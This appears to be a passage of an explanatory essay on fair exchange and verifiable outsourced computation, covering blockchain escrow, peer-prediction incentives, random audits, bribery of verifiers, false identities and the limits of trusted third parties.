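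Two parties who distrust each other cannot carry out a fair exchange by sending messages only to each other. Even and Yacobi proved this in 1980, and Pagnia and Gärtner returned to the question in 1999. Pagnia, Vogt and Gärtner explain the argument in *Fair Exchange* (2003) by supposing that a fair protocol exists. In some round, the client first has enough information to use the answer. The worker will take part in that round only if it already has the money, so at some earlier moment the worker had the money and the client did not have the answer. The worker could have stopped then, so the protocol was not fair.

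Splitting the job reduces the risk. If the parties split a job worth 12 into 100 equal parts and exchange them one by one, neither can steal much more than 0.12 at a time. But a yes-or-no answer cannot be split, and a half-finished computation may be worthless. *How to Use Bitcoin to Design Fair Protocols* (Bentov and Kumaresan, 2014) proposes compensating whoever loses out.

The traditional solution is a trustee who collects both parties' items, checks them and passes them on. Pagnia and colleagues require the trustee to follow a known procedure without siding with either party, and to eventually respond to every request. *Equilibria in Multiplayer Graph Games* (2026) describes an "optimistic" version, in which the parties swap directly and call the trustee only if one of them receives nothing. If the trustee can take back one of the items, Pagnia and colleagues advise the owner of that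 item to send it first. The client should therefore pay first, into an account that neither side controls, because a trustee can return money but cannot make the client forget an answer.

### A ledger that pays on delivery

Kumaresan and Bentov (2014), in *How to Use Bitcoin to Incentivize Correct Computations*, use a blockchain as that account.

1. The client locks up the reward and sets a condition and a deadline.
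2. If the worker publishes an answer that meets the condition before the deadline, the ledger pays the worker.
3. Otherwise, the ledger returns the money to the client.

The worker claims the money by publishing the answer, so neither side has to go first.

The simplest condition, that the answer matches the program's output, would require every miner to run the program, doing unpaid the work that the client is paying for. Kumaresan and Bentov therefore ask for a short validity proof, which in 2014 was 288 bytes long and took nine milliseconds to check. The check needs a verification key, and a dishonest client could supply one that rejects right answers. The worker could test its answer before publishing it and so avoid giving it away, but would still not be paid for the work. To prevent this, the client and the worker generate the key together.

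If both sides cooperate, the ledger doesn't need to check anything. The worker sends the answer and proof privately, and the client releases the money. If the client refuses, the worker can still publish the proof and claim the reward.

But claiming through the ledger costs money. *Formalizing Cost Fairness for Two-Party Exchange Protocols using Game Theory* (2022) points out that earlier work on fair exchange had ignored the cost of involving a third party. Suppose the reward is 12, the computation costs 10 and making a claim costs 3. A claim would leave the worker with 9, so the client can offer to settle privately for 9.5, and the worker will accept and lose 0.5 on the job. A worker who foresees this will ask for at least 13, or for a rule that the client pays the fee.

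The ledger is itself the trusted party, so it does not disprove Even and Yacobi's result. *Decentralized Fair Exchange with Advertising* (2025) states this assumption. The client and worker no longer have to trust each other or a bank, but they must trust the ledger's operators to apply its rules and keep it running. According to *SoK: Communication across distributed ledgers* (2019), communication between two blockchains also requires a trusted third party.

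### Why someone outside the game must evaluate part of the task

A ledger can hold the money without checking whether an answer is right. Comparing several workers' answers and paying them accordingly does not let the client avoid evaluation altogether, and a short argument shows why.

Suppose the client wants a hard task done, and the workers all know of an easier one, such as running a smaller model. The payments depend only on the workers' messages. Let P(a, b) be a worker's average payment if it does a while all the others do b, and let c(a) be the cost of doing a. If the client had asked for the easy task, honest work would be an equilibrium when, for every alternative s,

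P(easy, easy) − c(easy) ≥ P(s, easy) − c(s).

This condition does not depend on which task the client asked for. A payment rule that makes honesty an equilibrium for both tasks therefore also lets workers who were asked for the hard task do the easy one instead and receive what honest workers on the easy task would. If both tasks pay 12, and the hard one costs a worker 10 and the easy one 1, each worker nets 2 by doing the hard task as asked and 11 by doing the easy one instead.

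The argument assumes that the client uses the same rule for both tasks. A client who knows something about the right answers can design a rule that excludes some easy tasks, but rarely all. In the earlier example based on Zhao and colleagues' scheme, a tenth of tasks contain a flag, and two verifiers earn 2 each when their reports match. The client would soon notice if the verifiers never reported a flag, but they could both hash each task's input and report a flag whenever the hash fell in the lowest tenth of possible values. Their reports would always match and contain the expected number of flags. Each would earn 2 for almost no work, compared with 1 for honest checking, and neither could gain by changing strategy alone.

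Research on peer prediction has similar results. *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* considers students who grade each other's essays and can coordinate their grades by glancing at length or grammar. It proves that a payment rule based only on the students' reports cannot guarantee that honest grading pays everyone at least as well as every other equilibrium when the rule's designer doesn't know how the students' information is distributed. Paying students for agreeing with a teacher's random spot checks can make honest grading a dominant strategy. The researchers used such a system in a large class over three years.

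*Equilibrium Selection in Information Elicitation without Verification via Information Monotonicity* (2016) uses an argument closer to the one above. Participants can agree to relabel their answers, for example by reporting "bad" for "good", and a payment rule that uses no information about the likely answers cannot distinguish these reports from honest ones. Zhao and colleagues reject one well-known payment formula because a verifier who reverses every report still earns the full amount. *An Information Theoretic Framework For Designing Information Elicitation Mechanisms That Reward Truth-telling* (2016) treats relabelling as less of a concern because it takes as much effort as telling the truth. Switching to an easier task is a greater danger to a client because it saves effort.

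### How little evaluation is enough

The outside evaluation can be tiny and may never have to happen. In Kong and colleagues' mechanism, for example, the mere threat of checking one entry gives a worker reason to break a false agreement.

Crystal, Goren and Kominers (2025), in *Rationally Analyzing SHELBY*, show how rare checks change behavior in a storage network. Storage companies audit each other and earn a fee for every audit they report as passed. If the network accepts these reports without checking them, auditing costs money and earns nothing extra. The only pure equilibrium is then for nobody to store data or audit, and for everyone to report that all audits passed.

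Shelby prevents this by having the ledger inspect a random 0.02% of the positive reports. An auditor must then produce the storage proof that it says it received, or pay a fine. An auditor who collects the proofs without checking them is at risk only when a proof is faulty. If p is the inspection rate, r the auditor's fee, c the cost of an audit and ε the share of faulty proofs, the fine must be at least

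(1 − p)r/p + c/(εp).

Crystal and colleagues estimate that c is $0.0000001 and r is five times c. If 1% of proofs are faulty, a fine of about 5 cents is enough, and they assume a fine of at least $1,000. But the rarer faults are, the larger the fine must be, which is the verifier's dilemma again. If fewer than about one proof in two million is faulty, a $1,000 fine is too small to make checking worthwhile.

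The evaluator must also be outside the game. A committee whose pay depends only on its members' votes is another group of players, so the same argument applies to it, and even to a blockchain. Zhao and colleagues observe that Bitcoin miners are paid according to which blocks other miners accept, not whether those blocks are valid. They argue that this works in practice because Bitcoin blocks take so little effort to check. A blockchain is therefore more reliable for checking a single step or a short proof than for checking a whole computation.

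### Outside gains and bribes

Deposits deter a worker only if it has less to gain elsewhere. In the running example, a deposit of 988 and an audit rate of 2% keep a worker from guessing. Now suppose an outsider offers the worker G if a deliberately wrong answer is accepted. The worker refuses only if

p(r + D) ≥ c + (1 − p)G.

The left side is 20 and c is 10, so an offer of just over 10 is enough to corrupt a worker with almost 1,000 at stake. At the same audit rate, the worker would need a deposit of about 49,500 at stake to refuse an offer of 1,000. If the client audited half of all answers, a deposit of 1,008 would be enough.

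The client may not know how large G is, especially if strangers can bet on the answer. Its best defence is to cap the money any one answer can release and to check answers more often when more depends on them, although neither measure limits side bets.

A briber can remove the risk to the worker's deposit by paying the verifiers too. Suppose a false answer is worth 10,000 to the briber and a verifier would earn 1,000 by exposing it. The briber can promise each verifier 1,001 if the answer stands, and can afford to pay up to nine verifiers this way. Smart contracts such as Dong and colleagues' Colluder's contract can make these promises enforceable. Letting anyone challenge the answer is a better defence than adding a tenth verifier to a fixed list, because the briber cannot know whom to pay. Rewards for secretly reporting bribes also help. But an open system is safe only if someone the briber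 has not paid checks the answer.

No payment rule helps if the coalition also controls the referee. TrueBit's referee is Ethereum, which Teutsch and Reitwießner assume attackers cannot subvert. They add that any other universally trusted computer could replace Ethereum, but TrueBit would still need an honest referee.

### False identities and missing participants

False accounts can be cheap because attackers who go undetected get their deposits back. If honest participants have deposited $10 million in total, an attacker can hold half of all deposits by depositing another $10 million. At 5% annual interest, this costs about $9,600 a week.

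Crystal and colleagues prove that a coalition of fewer than half of Shelby's storage companies can gain only by skipping audits of its own members. With 40 members, this saves at most $0.00016 per round. But they assume that each account belongs to a separate participant, and they leave the effect of false accounts to future work. The best protection against false accounts is a design that needs only one honest participant, such as refereed delegation, where 99 false accounts cannot outvote a single honest account.

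Even so, at least one independent party has to take part. *V3rified* (Terzoglou, Gong and colleagues, 2026) shows that this is difficult to guarantee even when the client can check answers easily. Its client has a fixed budget and does not know what the computation costs each worker. The client can attract no more workers than the largest number whose combined costs fit within the budget.

Suppose two workers have costs of 5 and 7, and the client has a budget of 12, just enough to cover both. If the client splits the budget equally among everyone who submits a right answer, each would receive 6, so the worker with a cost of 7 stays out. If the client instead pays everything to the fastest worker, only that worker takes part. If the client asks the workers for their costs, they have a reason to exaggerate.

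Terzoglou and colleagues prove that splitting the budget equally always attracts at least half of the possible number of workers, and that no payment rule can guarantee a larger share in every case. If the budget could cover many workers, paying more for earlier answers raises the guaranteed share towards 1 − 1/e, or about 63%. No rule based only on when answers arrive can do better in the limit. Such rules also cannot guarantee both broad participation and speed unless the client knows more about how workers' costs relate to their speed. An auction can come close to both, but workers must first submit bids.

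These results assume that each submission comes from a different worker. But an equal split rewards workers for submitting under several names, as it does in Truebit's system, so ten submissions may all come from one worker.

### Randomness, data and messages

Random audits deter cheating much less effectively if the worker can influence the draw. If a worker selected for an audit can force one new draw, the audit rate falls from 2% to 0.04%, because both draws must now select the worker. In the running example, the reward and deposit would then have to total 50,000 instead of 1,000.

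The client and worker can each contribute a secret number, but this does not fully solve the problem, because whoever reveals last can see the result and refuse to continue. Bentov and Kumaresan list fair coin tossing alongside fair exchange as impossible. The best defence is to treat a refusal as a failed audit, so that stopping the draw carries the same penalty as being caught cheating.

Verifiers also need the task's data. Erasure coding adds redundant pieces to a file so that anyone can rebuild it from only some of them, which makes the data harder to withhold. If two thirds of the pieces are enough, an attacker has to withhold more than a third to make the file unrecoverable. A verifier who requests 20 random pieces then has at least a 99.97% chance of finding that at least one is missing.

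Proving to a referee whether data was delivered is hard because, as Pagnia and colleagues explain, only the recipient knows when a message arrived. If the recipient says the data never came, the referee cannot tell whether the sender withheld it or the recipient is lying. Publishing the data on the ledger settles the dispute, but this becomes expensive for large inputs.

A challenger also depends on the ledger to record its messages before their deadlines. Terzoglou and colleagues cite figures showing that three builders, who assemble blocks for others to publish, can produce more than 90% of Ethereum's blocks. If they agreed to exclude a message and had a 90% chance of assembling each block, they would have a 12% chance of keeping it out for 20 blocks in a row, or about four minutes. Their chance of keeping it out for an hour would be less than one in a trillion. Longer deadlines are therefore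 a good defence against partial control of the ledger, but no deadline helps if the attacker controls every block.

### Who does each job

The table shows who takes on the five jobs of a trusted third party in each of the main designs.

| Design | Recomputes the task | Settles disputes | Holds the money | Supplies randomness | Establishes identity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random audits with fines | Client, for some tasks | Client | Client | Client | Client |
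| Scoring-rule payment | Client, for one random case | Client | Client | Client | Not needed for one worker |
| Prisoner's contract | Third party, if answers differ | Third party | Smart contract | Not needed | Client, who must choose two separate companies |
| Minimal refereed mechanism | Client, one small part if reports differ | Client | Client | Not needed for a single task | Client, who must choose two separate workers |
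| TrueBit (2017 design) | Verifiers who hope for a jackpot | Smart contract, by executing one step | Smart contract | Worker's secret string and a block hash | Nobody; each account needs a deposit |
| Arbitrum One | Anyone who chooses to check | Smart contract, by executing one step | Smart contract | Not needed | Nobody; each claim needs a deposit |
| Ledger payment with a validity proof | Nobody; miners check the proof | Ledger | Ledger | Client and worker, who create the key together | Not needed for one worker |

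A client who audits, judges and holds the fines has as much power over the worker as any third party would. Smart contracts remove most of that power, but the client and worker must then place their trust in the ledger and the contract's code.

### A correct answer to the wrong question

None of the five jobs includes checking that the client has asked for the right thing. Pagnia and colleagues note that checking an item requires a complete and formal description of it, which is usually very hard to write and often impossible. In one of their examples, a buyer wants a text on some subject and checks only that it contains certain keywords. A seller who knows this can string the keywords together and get paid.

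A buyer could also design the check to secretly send them the seller's item and then report that the item failed. The best defence is to run the check in a sandbox, an isolated environment that blocks outside communication. But some checks need outside information, such as whether someone has already spent a digital coin.

The client describes an outsourced computation by supplying a program, and every scheme enforces what that program does, even if the client meant something else. Suppose 1% of programs contain a mistake that makes their answers useless. Honest workers and verifiers will all agree on those answers, so extra verifiers cannot bring the client's error rate below 1%. The client could pay two programmers to write the program separately and compare the results. If their mistakes were independent, both programs would be wrong only 0.01% of the time, and when only one was wrong,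 the results would usually differ. But programmers who work from the same unclear instructions are likely to misunderstand them in the same way.
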